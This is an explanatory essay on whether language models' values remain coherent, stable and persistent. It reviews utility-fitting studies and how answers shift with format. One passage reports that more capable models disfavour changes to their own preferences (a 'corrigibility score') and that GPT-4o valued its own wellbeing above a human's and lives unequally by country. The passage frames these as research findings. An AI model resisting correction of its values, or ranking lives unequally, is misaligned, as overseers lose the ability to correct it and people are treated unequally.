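# Whether a language model's values can stay the same over time if its preferences depend on context

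## What does it mean to ask whether a model's values stayed the same?

Whether a language model's values can stay the same over time is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It matters in practice because models are tested before they are used. A company might test a model in March, find that it puts honesty above flattery, and release it to people who will use it in September in conversations that nobody tested. The March result helps them only if that preference carries over to those conversations. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that if an agent's choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in a related one, nobody can rely on the agent, even if each choice is reasonable on its own.

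Two sets of findings seem to conflict. Some researchers find that larger models' choices fit a single ranking of outcomes better than smaller models' choices do, as if each larger model had settled priorities. Others find that models' choices shift with the wording, the response format, the task and the conversation so far. If these shifts are fundamental enough, it is unclear whether a model had definite values in March that its values in September could match.

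### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Formally, it is a probability distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token xᵢ (a word or a piece of one), given all the tokens before it (Andreas, 2022, *Language Models as Agent Models*). The model's *weights* are the numbers that determine this distribution. Training sets them, and they then stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

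The *prompt* is the text that a user or a program gives the model to respond to. The full input usually also includes standing instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, and notes from past sessions. *Context* means everything in the input besides the question itself, including the task, the role, the earlier conversation and any stored memory. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "deployment context" for one part of this, the high-level task, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, during which a choice between two options comes up.

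*Sampling* turns the probabilities into text. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the input, and repeats. The same weights and input can therefore produce option A on one run and option B on the next, so estimating the probability of either answer takes many runs.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the usual stages as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and further stages that optimize it for human or AI preferences, for instance by teaching it to favour the better of two candidate answers. The resulting model has a default *persona*, the character it presents in a conversation, and a prompt can make it adopt others.

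### Preferences, values and three kinds of consistency

Philosophers usually treat a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which somebody rates X above Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives this definition and describes a dispute over whether machines can have preferences. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, and that a machine can at most behave as though it had them. Functionalists count whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour as a preference. Researchers can ask whether a model's values stayed the same without settling this dispute. They need only define a *preference* as a disposition to choose one outcome over another, which they infer from choices, ratings or text. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) likewise claims only that a model behaves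 as if preference orderings had generated its choices, and makes no claim about the mechanism.

A *value* is a more general priority, such as honesty or human life, that explains many preferences. For example, a man might point out that a waiter has undercharged him, tell a friend that her business plan is weak, and refuse to pad his CV. Honesty explains all three preferences. Nobody observes the value directly. An observer infers preferences from choices and values from preferences, and either inference can be wrong.

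*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values more strictly, as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows across diverse contexts. Under this definition, a model whose preferences changed with the context would have no values at all, so whether a model's values are stable would be settled by definition rather than by evidence. It seems better to leave stability out of the definition and ask about it separately.

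Everyday talk of "consistent values" mixes up three properties: coherence, stability and persistence. *Coherence* means that the preferences shown in one setting fit a single ranking without contradictions. Suppose that when Marta eats alone at a café, she chooses soup over salad, salad over a burger, and soup over a burger. These choices are coherent, but they would contradict each other if she chose the burger over the soup. *Stability* is how far preferences stay alike when the context or the way of asking changes but the chooser does not. When Marta comes with colleagues on Fridays, she ranks the burger first, then salad, then soup. This ranking is also coherent, but her preferences are not stable across the two settings. *Persistence* is how far preferences stay alike from an earlier to a later time under matched conditions. If Marta still picks soup when alone and a burger on Fridays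 a year later, her preferences have persisted in both settings, even though they differ between them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for the human annotators whose ratings are used in post-training. It lists consistency over time, robustness to equivalent wordings and coherent structure as separate marks of a genuine preference. Testing the first requires repeating items across sessions, and testing the second requires rewording them. Ajayi and colleagues, by contrast, combine two requirements when they say that a model's character consists in stable values "over different situations and over time". Marta meets only the requirement about time.

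We can describe all three properties of a model with a single expression, P(A ≻ B | w, c), the probability that the model with weights w picks A over B in context c.

- To test coherence, a researcher holds w and c fixed and compares many pairs of outcomes.
- To test stability, she holds w and the pair fixed and changes c, or the way of asking.
- To test persistence, she compares an earlier with a later time and keeps c matched.

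### Three spans of time

"Over time" can mean forty minutes or two years, and different things can change in each case.

A model's weights stay constant within one conversation, but its context grows with every turn, and the model computes each answer from all the text so far. New claims and corrections may lead it to revise earlier answers, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes for factual judgments. The network's internal activity can also shift, because it depends on the same text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracks such shifts for concepts like factuality. Suppose a model favours candour at the second turn and tact at the fortieth. If someone asks the question again with only the original context, the original probabilities return.

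A second span of time covers multiple conversations linked by memory. A new conversation ordinarily starts without the old one, but some products store notes about a user or a project and add them to the input of the next session. Although the weights stay constant, the notes can change a model's answers a lot over months, and two people who use the same model may end up with assistants that choose differently. The whole difference comes from the stored text, which somebody could edit or delete.

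The passage of time therefore does not change a model whose weights stay fixed. P depends on w and c, and the date can affect it only as words in the input. The same input to the same weights gives the same probabilities a year later, apart from small numerical differences in how the hardware does the sums, whereas a person who answers a survey again after a year is a year older. As long as nobody changes the weights, persistence under exactly matched conditions is almost guaranteed, and any change in the underlying preferences that a user notices over several weeks is a failure of stability, caused by differences in context.

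The third span covers versions with different weights, whether from further training or a new release. Only here can P change while c stays exactly the same. Other things may change too, such as the size of the network, the training data and the default persona. Users can't reliably tell which span they are in from a product's name, because a company can replace the weights without changing the name, or rewrite the standing instructions without changing the weights.

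### What the asker takes for granted

Asking whether a model's values have stayed the same assumes that something has those values. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) lists several candidates for what holds a model's beliefs: the model itself, a single instance (the model together with particular text in its context window), or the model while it inhabits a certain persona. Instances with the same weights can differ because their texts differ. The question changes depending on which candidate has the values. An instance lasts no longer than its conversation, so nobody can ask whether its values survived an update. If the weights have the values, an update creates a second bearer of values, and comparing it with the first is more like comparing two siblings than comparing the same woman at thirty and at forty.

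The question also assumes that the model had a definite value at each of the two times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a ranking. Some gaps hide a complete ranking that reflection or observation would uncover. Others can close in several ways, and it is "genuinely undetermined" which way they will. Still others never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Suppose a model's ranking of honesty against kindness has a gap of the second kind, and the model closes it one way when asked to choose in March and the other way when asked in September. Its answers differ, but it has not lost any value it had in March.

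Finally, we need a relation that determines when two values count as the same. Suppose a model picks the honest reply over the kind one in 90% of draws before an update and in 70% after it. It still prefers the honest reply, but less strongly. A new belief can also change a preference without changing the value behind it. A shopper who switches from butter to margarine after reading about heart disease cares about her health as much as before. *Value identity*, the claim that the values at a later time are the same as those at an earlier time, is neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone specifies the relation.

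A question is *well defined* if its terms fix an answer, even if nobody knows it yet, and research can't answer a question that isn't well defined. "Did the first flight from Lisbon to Oslo last year carry an even number of passengers?" is well defined, provided there was such a flight, even if the airline has lost the passenger list. "Is the fare from Lisbon to Oslo the same as last year?" is not, because airlines sell the seats on one plane at many prices, which depend on the day of booking, the class and the website. There was no single fare last year to compare with this year's, so searching through old receipts would not answer the question.

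Fares are real and some of them did go up, but the receipts can't settle the original question because there are many fares and it can't be answered with one number. A more specific question, such as "Does this airline charge the same for an economy seat booked four weeks ahead on its own site?", does have an answer once the asker has decided whether to correct for inflation and, if the airline has since merged with a rival, whose prices to count.

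### Reading off and constructing

Whether "the model's values" resembles "the fare" depends on how preferences form. In classical economics, a decision maker already has a complete ranking of the options and chooses the highest. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), drawing on two decades of psychology experiments with people, argues that when choices are important, complex or unfamiliar, people don't "read off" their preferences from some "master list". They build them on the spot from the considerations that the wording, response format and situation bring to mind. The paper illustrates this with a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them, an example borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler.

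A *context-constructed preference* is one formed while answering, from features of the context, rather than read from an existing ranking. It need not be arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences, which carry partial information about what a person weighs, from "non-attitudes", which are answers with no preference behind them. A constructed preference can also be stable. Marta might decide on lunch afresh every day and still choose soup whenever she is alone, because the same situation gives her the same reasons. *Constructing Stable Preferences* holds that people's preferences often consolidate over time. We can expect a known prior ranking to hold in a setting nobody has tried, whereas we can expect a constructed preference to recur there if the setting raises the same considerations, which we have to check.

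The constructive description is a natural one for language models because they learn from text by many people who disagree. Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author. To continue an article well, a model trained on the encyclopedia must infer from the opening what kind of author wrote it, then write as that author would. Each article by an author of the first two kinds is consistent, but the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition, and that the beliefs belong to the authors it models in context.

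The same argument applies to preferences, because web text comes from millions of people who rank loyalty, honesty and comfort in incompatible ways, and the context helps determine whose ranking a model continues. Chawla and colleagues argue that this is also true of post-training, since the annotators whose feedback shapes the assistant may apply different value systems to the same comparison. They describe the resulting model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives whose weighted sum produces each answer.

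Preferences that come from many perspectives may still become consistent. Post-training rewards some ways of answering over others, so it might turn those perspectives into something close to a single ranking. Trhlik and colleagues argue instead that it changes style and format and leaves the underlying representations of value largely intact. But a child also hears incompatible advice from parents, teachers and books, and can still grow up with settled priorities.

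## What shows that preferences become more coherent as models grow?

Much of the evidence that a single ranking can account for a model's choices comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have value systems of their own or only repeat opinions from their training data. They collected thousands of choices from each model and found that a single ranking accounted for them better in more capable models. They released the paper in February 2025 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. Both versions cover models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so results for newer models could be quite different.

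### From A-or-B answers to a ranking

Preferences must be *complete* and *transitive* for a single ranking to represent them. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When preferences over a finite set of outcomes have both properties, there is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number such that the chooser prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number. The numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so for Marta's solitary lunches, assigning 3, 2 and 1 to soup, salad and burger is equivalent to assigning 100, 5 and 0.

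No model meets this standard perfectly, if only because sampling makes its answers vary, so the researchers measured how close each model came. They assembled 500 outcomes, each a short sentence, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed a model two outcomes at a time as options A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". This format is called a *forced choice* because the model must pick one option and cannot declare a tie. Since a model may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question ten times in one order and ten times in the other, then combined the 20 answers into a probability.

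Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and asking 20 times about each would take about 2.5 million queries per model. The researchers instead asked about 8,965 pairs, most of which they chose adaptively. They started with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted provisional scores. They then added batches of 500 pairs, favouring outcomes that had close scores and few comparisons so far, and refitted the scores after each batch. Comparing outcomes with very different scores adds little information, much as a chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner reveals almost nothing new about their relative strength. In the revised version, the researchers make explicit that they tested the final scores on other randomly chosen pairs that they had kept out of the fitting.

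### The Thurstonian model

The scores come from a *utility model*, a set of numbers, one or more per outcome, that somebody fits so that higher numbers predict which outcome the chooser picks. Mazeika and colleagues used a type that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². In each comparison, the model behaves as if it drew one number from each outcome's curve and chose the outcome with the larger number. The probability that it picks x over y is then

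P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

Suppose that receiving $5,000 has a mean of 1, receiving a coffee mug has a mean of 0, and spending three hours translating legal documents has a mean of −1. (These numbers are invented.) Each has a variance of 0.5, so the square root in the formula is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the model predicts three probabilities:

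- the money over the mug: Φ(1), or 84%
- the mug over the translating: Φ(1), or 84%
- the money over the translating: Φ(2), or 98%

Now suppose a language model's answers match the first two predictions, but it picks the translating over the money 60% of the time. The first result requires the money to have a higher mean than the mug, and the second requires the mug to have a higher mean than the translating. The money must therefore have a higher mean than the translating, so the formula predicts that the model will pick the money over the translating more than 50% of the time, whatever the variances are. No set of numbers fits all three results, so even the best fit must get at least one wrong.

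With 500 outcomes, the utility model has 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) to fit 8,965 comparisons. Contradictions like this one could turn up throughout the data, and random answers would be very unlikely to produce a good fit. But the main score is more lenient than the formula, because it only counts how often the predicted and observed probabilities favor the same outcome. A predicted 98% and an observed 55% therefore count as a match.

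The fitted utilities also have no fixed zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A utility of 1 in one model therefore can't be compared directly with a utility of 1 in another model, or in a later version of the same one.

### How coherence changes with capability

The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. When they write that coherence grows "with scale", they mean that it correlates with these scores, which tend to be higher in larger models. They count 18 open models and five proprietary ones, although the appendix lists 28 open ones. Higher-scoring models are often newer and have different post-training too, so correlations across a few dozen models can't tell us whether size itself makes preferences more coherent. The main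 correlations are:

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with MMLU score |
| --- | --- |
| Average confidence in a choice | 0.87 |
| Frequency of preference cycles (log scale) | −0.79 |
| Correct predictions on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
| Error in valuing gambles with stated odds | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing gambles with unstated odds | −0.68 |
| Free-form answers that match the top-ranked outcome | 0.87 |
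| Differences between models of similar ability | −0.98 |
| Acceptance of changes to its own preferences | −0.64 |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option, averaged over pairs. GPT-4o reached 90.3%. The revised version adds a baseline that answers A or B at random, which scored 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 random answers seldom split exactly ten to ten. Mazeika and colleagues treat confidence as a proxy for completeness, since a model with high confidence takes a side on most pairs. But a forced choice makes every model take a side, so only a test with a neutral option could show whether a model would rather not choose. A model's confident answers could still contradict each other across pairs, so the researchers also looked for cycles.

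A *cycle* is a violation of transitivity in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a cycle occurred. They report that the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. The revised version gives GPT-4o's rate as a logarithm, −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the base is ten, as on the paper's chart. On the same reading, the random baseline is about 33%. Either figure for the large models is low enough to rule out the idea that their answers to this kind of question are noise.

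Predictions on held-out pairs test the whole ranking. The fitted utilities predicted the winner in 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for the random baseline. Some of these pairs are presumably easy, because any sensible ranking puts the asteroid below the kayak, and the average can be high even if errors are frequent among closely ranked outcomes. Still, if each of the model's answers were unrelated to the others, the utilities would predict far fewer than 92% of the winners.

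These three measures show that one ranking summarizes most of a model's choices, but they don't show that the ranking reflects values. If a program always picked whichever option came first in the alphabet, its choices would show complete confidence, contain no cycles, and fit a utility function perfectly, but we wouldn't say that it values asteroids more than kayaks. A system's choices must be coherent before we can attribute a single set of values to it, but many trivial systems also make coherent choices. The other measures are meant to test whether the ranking behaves as values would.

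### Does the ranking behave like a set of values?

Someone who values outcomes, and isn't just sorting descriptions, should value a gamble according to what she might win. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. This is the *expected utility property*. The researchers estimated the utility of such gambles from the models' choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. A model could learn this rule as arithmetic, so the researchers' results for gambles with unstated odds are more informative. In those, a model has to combine its ranking of the outcomes with what it knows about the world. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 came close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each was.

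The researchers also tested whether models value a step according to the outcomes it is likely to lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios with stated probabilities, such as one in which Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he does not. More capable models made smaller errors (the correlation between MMLU score and error was −0.56). When the researchers replaced the probabilities with implausible ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much larger. The models may therefore have relied more on familiar associations, such as the one between hard work and success, than on the stated probabilities.

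The internal evidence comes from *linear probes*, simple formulas that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's internal activity. The probes predicted an outcome's utility from the activity that occurred while the model processed that outcome alone. In small models, they predicted choices little better than chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. This suggests that a large model represents something like an evaluation of an outcome before it is given any alternative, which would make "reading off" a fair description of at least part of how it answers. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it chooses. The probe could also be picking up how good or bad people generally consider an outcome. A model needs this information to predict human text, whether or not it guides the model's own choices.

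The rankings of more capable models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence" and suspect that overlapping training data causes it. The correlation of −0.98 in the table probably makes the trend look more regular than it is, because each data point measures the spread among a model and its four nearest neighbours in exam score, so adjacent points share many of the same models. The revised version also cautions that two models could rank an outcome differently because of their beliefs rather than their values. For example, a model that believes cancer was cured long ago may put little value on hearing that it has been cured. If convergence holds up, it shows that the rankings are not accidents of individual training runs. It also means that a similar ranking in a model's successor is weak evidence that the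 successor inherited it, since an unrelated model of similar ability might have it too.

The test closest to ordinary behaviour used open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire. In the largest models, more than 60% of answers named the outcome with the highest utility, based on utilities the researchers had estimated separately. This is better evidence than more A-or-B answers would be, because it shows that the estimated utilities also predict answers in a different format. The figure is much lower than 92%, but the two aren't directly comparable because an open question has many possible answers. The painting question also tests only what a model writes about an imaginary fire, not how it acts.

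The revised version makes a stronger claim than the first when it states that the results establish "for the first time" that language models have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense. Its conclusion is more cautious, referring to the emergence of "internal utilities" where the first version had "genuine internal utilities". It also moves most of the findings about particular values to appendices and adds a list of limitations. One is that utilities handle absolute prohibitions badly, because a rule such as "never torture anyone, whatever the benefit" would need a utility of negative infinity. If a model has values of this kind, this type of utility model can't represent them properly.

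### Exchange rates

Utilities also let researchers compare quantities. An *exchange rate* is how much of one good a model's choices treat as equal to a given amount of another. To estimate it, Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes with different amounts N of the same good X, such as numbers of lives in one country, and fitted a curve to their utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

The logarithm means that each doubling of the amount adds the same utility. Setting the two curves equal gives the amount M of another good Y that matches N units of X. If both curves have a slope a of 1, then M = N·e^(b_X − b_Y). If b_X is 2.3 higher than b_Y, M is about 10 times N, so the model's choices would imply that one unit of X has the same utility as about ten units of Y.

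By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny ranking one country's people above another's when asked directly. They interpret the exchange rates as revealing implicit values that the denial hides. That may be right, but the denial is also the model's answer to a question about values, and the fit doesn't establish that the A-or-B answers are more authentic.

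Exchange rates are also sensitive to small changes, because the utilities are in an exponent. With a slope of 1, a shift of only 0.7 in one curve's b value doubles the rate. A small change in how a model answers can therefore look like a large change in what it values, which matters when comparing the rates of two versions of a model, or of one model across different tasks.

### Preferences about later preferences

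One experiment measured how models value future changes to their own preferences. The researchers took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and wrote new outcomes describing a future in which its preference had reversed. A reversal counts as more severe when the two original outcomes were further apart in utility. The researchers then re-estimated the utilities with the reversals included and calculated the correlation between each reversal's severity and its utility. They call this correlation a *corrigibility score*, after the term for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. A low score means that the model assigns lower utility to more severe reversals.

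More capable models had lower scores, meaning they were more averse to deep changes in their preferences. An agent with values would plausibly show this pattern. If you care about curing malaria, you have a reason to want to keep caring, because you would do less about malaria if you stopped. But a model might also rank "you come to prefer the asteroid" low just because the sentence describes something bad. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

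A model's dislike of change doesn't prevent its preferences from changing either. In the same paper, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 preference questions to imitate the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A fairly small amount of training moved many of its preferences to match a target someone else had chosen.

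The researchers also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount after one to 60 months, and estimated how quickly the value of money fell with delay. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices tend to do. Unlike exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage each month, hyperbolic discounting can make a preference reverse as time passes. Suppose money t months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value. Then $1,200 in three months is worth $923, so $1,000 now is better. But $1,200 in 27 months is worth $324, while $1,000 in 24 months is worth only $294. Someone who discounts like this will plan to wait for the $1,200, then change her mind two years later when she can have the $1,000 immediately, although her way of valuing money has stayed the same. The experiment did not test for such reversals. If they occurred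 in a model, they would come from the dates in its input, and an observer who compared only the choices could mistake them for a change in its values.

### Which changes of context did the researchers test?

The results so far come from one way of asking, so they concern coherence. Stability needs different tests, and the paper has some, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only. The researchers re-estimated the utilities after making five kinds of change:

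- translating the questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish
- altering capitalization, punctuation and spacing, or adding typing errors
- rephrasing the question, for instance as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- relabelling the options, for example as Red and Blue or 1 and 2
- placing the question after a long software-engineering task

The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly with one another, and randomly generated utilities did not. The translations are especially useful because they rule out explanations like the alphabet program, which would give a different ranking in each language. The researchers also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes while revealing more and more of a programming task, and those utilities barely changed. However, a correlation over the whole set of outcomes can stay high even when many close pairs switch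 order, because the outcomes at the extremes affect it most.

The order of the options affected some of the models' answers. On some pairs, GPT-4o picked A whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it took the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, also made the utility model fit better for many language models. The example is persuasive for that pair, but the better fit is weaker evidence, because averaging would also help if models had a bias towards one letter that overrode their weaker preferences. Either way, the order of the options decides some answers,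 and the method removes this influence before measuring coherence.

None of the five changes gives a model a reason to choose differently. For example, neither a typing error nor a patch for a plotting library affects whether a kayak is better than a horse. The checks leave out changes that users routinely make, such as giving the model a role, arguing with it for 20 turns, asking for a rating or an essay instead of a single-letter answer, or storing notes about what the user likes.

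Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers did change the role. To place models on a map of American politics, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians, using instructions like "You are Joe Biden". The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. A single sentence of context was enough to produce a very different ranking from the same weights. In the notation P(A ≻ B | w, c), the paper shows that P is orderly for the default c and for superficial variations on it, but w alone does not determine the ranking.

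### Later studies

The method also works on at least one newer model. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied it to GPT-5.1, using 144 teaching scenarios derived from 48 educational principles. For each principle, one scenario followed it, one was neutral and one went against it. He had the model choose between the scenarios in all 10,296 pairs, ten times each. The choices were 99.78% transitive, and a Thurstonian model matched 92.79% of them. These figures are similar to GPT-4o's, but they can't show a trend because he tested only one model in one domain. A third of the scenarios also go against a principle on purpose, which probably makes many of the choices easy. He does not mention holding back any pairs for testing, so the Thurstonian model may have been tested on the same answers it was fitted to.

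Autenrieth also asked 23 experts to rate the principles. They disagreed most about emotional matters, such as whether an AI system should attend to learners' emotional wellbeing. GPT-5.1's choices on these matters were also coherent, and favoured emotional responsiveness. Since the experts had no consensus on these matters, the model's ranking was not just a copy of their views.

Zhang and colleagues used a different method to test far more models, 106 in total. They gave each model 242 items from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, in 625 contexts that varied economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They then converted the answers into a profile on ten broad values, such as security, achievement and tradition. Each model rated the items separately, so the study cannot detect cycles or test how well a single ranking of outcomes fits. It can measure how concentrated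 a model's values are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a concentrated "value core" around which their answers fluctuate, and that 11 of 21 representative models vary less than any national group in the survey. They also find that the values a model expresses shift with the context, with step-by-step reasoning, and from one release to the next.

Their evidence on growth is mixed. They write that larger models have denser cores, and most of the advanced closed models lie closest to the same type of human respondent, which resembles the convergence in *Utility Engineering*. But the dispersion within each model doesn't follow this pattern. It averages 0.159 for the closed models, compared with 0.110 for the smaller open ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest of all at 0.480. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, dispersion falls with size, from 0.210 at 3 billion parameters to 0.069 at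 14 billion. OpenAI's models show no steady trend across releases, with 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5. The "mini" versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 vary less than the full versions.

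## How much do a model's answers depend on the way it is asked?

Mazeika and colleagues had models pick A or B, while Zhang and colleagues had them rate questionnaire items one at a time. Each study found some order in the answers, but neither shows that both formats would reveal the same order. If a company measures a model's values with ratings in March and with choices in September, and the two formats disagree, the values will appear to have changed even though the weights are the same.

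### Reversed scales and rated letters

The smallest changes alter only how the question and its possible answers appear. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. One question asks how important religion is in your life. In one version, 1 means "Very important" and 4 means "Not at all important", and the other version reverses the scale. They also varied whether the model had to reply with only a number or with the full text of an option.

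Neither change in format is a reason to consider religion more or less important, but all five models' answers shifted significantly. To judge the size of the shifts, the researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with differences between countries. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and many of the format effects were larger. On a four-point scale, moving about one answer in three by one step in the same direction would produce an effect of 0.114. A researcher who wanted to know which country a model most resembles could therefore get a different result just by reversing the scale.

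This comparison can make the effects look larger than they are. National averages differ less than individuals do, because averaging hides most of the disagreement within a country. The researchers also set the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so the software takes the most probable token each time. This removes most of the randomness but magnifies small shifts near a tie. If reversing the scale lowers the probability of "Rather important" from 51% to 49%, and the next option rises from 49% to 51%, the recorded answer moves a full step.

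In another experiment, the same models judged job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, along six cultural dimensions devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Khan and colleagues then had the models rate 600 pairs of letters, varying four features of the task. The last column counts the dimensions on which an effect as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

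| What changed | Range of effect sizes | Dimensions with a clear effect (of six) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 |
| Using four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 |
| Rating as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 |
| Giving reasons or only a rating | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 |

Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning had the largest effect, but only on some subjects. The effect was 0.770 for letters that stressed the long or the short term, and 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. When a model writes its reasons first, it computes the rating from text that includes considerations that were absent when it gave only a number.

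### When the model can decline to choose

Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had seemed to value lives differently by country in the original study because the forced choice did not allow a tie. Using the same 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. One scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, and the other had four points and no middle option. They asked about every pair in both orders and ran the test three times, for 330 answers per scale.

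GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so each country scored exactly 0.50. The researchers used a temperature of 1, as in the original study, so a deterministic setting can't explain the identical answers.

The two studies calculated different quantities. The original study derived exchange rates from choices between different numbers of lives, while Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of one life against another. Their result on the four-point scale reproduces the general finding that GPT-4o ranks countries unequally, but not the rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life. Their result on the five-point scale doesn't show how adding a neutral option to the original questions would have affected that rate.

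Khan and colleagues treat the ranking of countries as a product of the format. Someone who has to choose between two identical tins of tomatoes will take one, but that doesn't mean she values it more. Indifference alone would not produce a ranking, though. If a model always answered A when it was indifferent, asking each question in both orders would give every country a score of 0.50. Chance might explain some of the differences, since each score rests on only 60 answers. Any differences not due to chance must come from something associated with the countries' names that consistently swayed the answers.

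The neutral answer may also hide a leaning. Post-training plausibly teaches a model to describe all lives as equally valuable, and the middle of the scale lets it do so. A manager can sincerely claim no preference between applicants from two cities and still invite more people from one of them. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found something similar in a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral replies to about 84% of general questions about principles, although it was told to choose one of two answers. In concrete scenarios, it took sides. This suggests that a neutral reply to a general question doesn't reliably predict what a model will choose in a particular case. But the scenarios also offered only two options, so they could have created preferences in the same way as the four-point scale.

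Varying the number of lives while keeping the neutral option would help separate these explanations. Suppose GPT-4o could save one person in Japan or two in the United States, or answer "No preference". If it values all lives equally, it should save the two. If the exchange rate describes a real leaning, it should save the one. If it still answers "No preference", it is declining to compare the lives. Khan and colleagues offered only one life against one life, where equal valuation and a refusal to compare produce the same answer.

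Either scale could be right, depending on what someone wants to predict. A program that has to decide which of two patients to treat first faces something like the four-point scale, while a chatbot asked by a user whether some lives matter more can answer that they don't.

### Ratings, choices and free text

The studies above changed details of a question but still asked for a rating or a choice. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings and choices with free-text answers, using 5,144 situations from four existing datasets. It tested 35 model configurations with up to 35 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Twenty had been trained to follow instructions, and the other fifteen were base models without that training. The study did not include the largest commercial models, so its results may not apply to them.

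Each configuration responded to the same situations in three ways:

- It rated prewritten responses one at a time, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- It chose between two prewritten responses, once in each order.
- It wrote its own short answer without seeing any of the prewritten ones.

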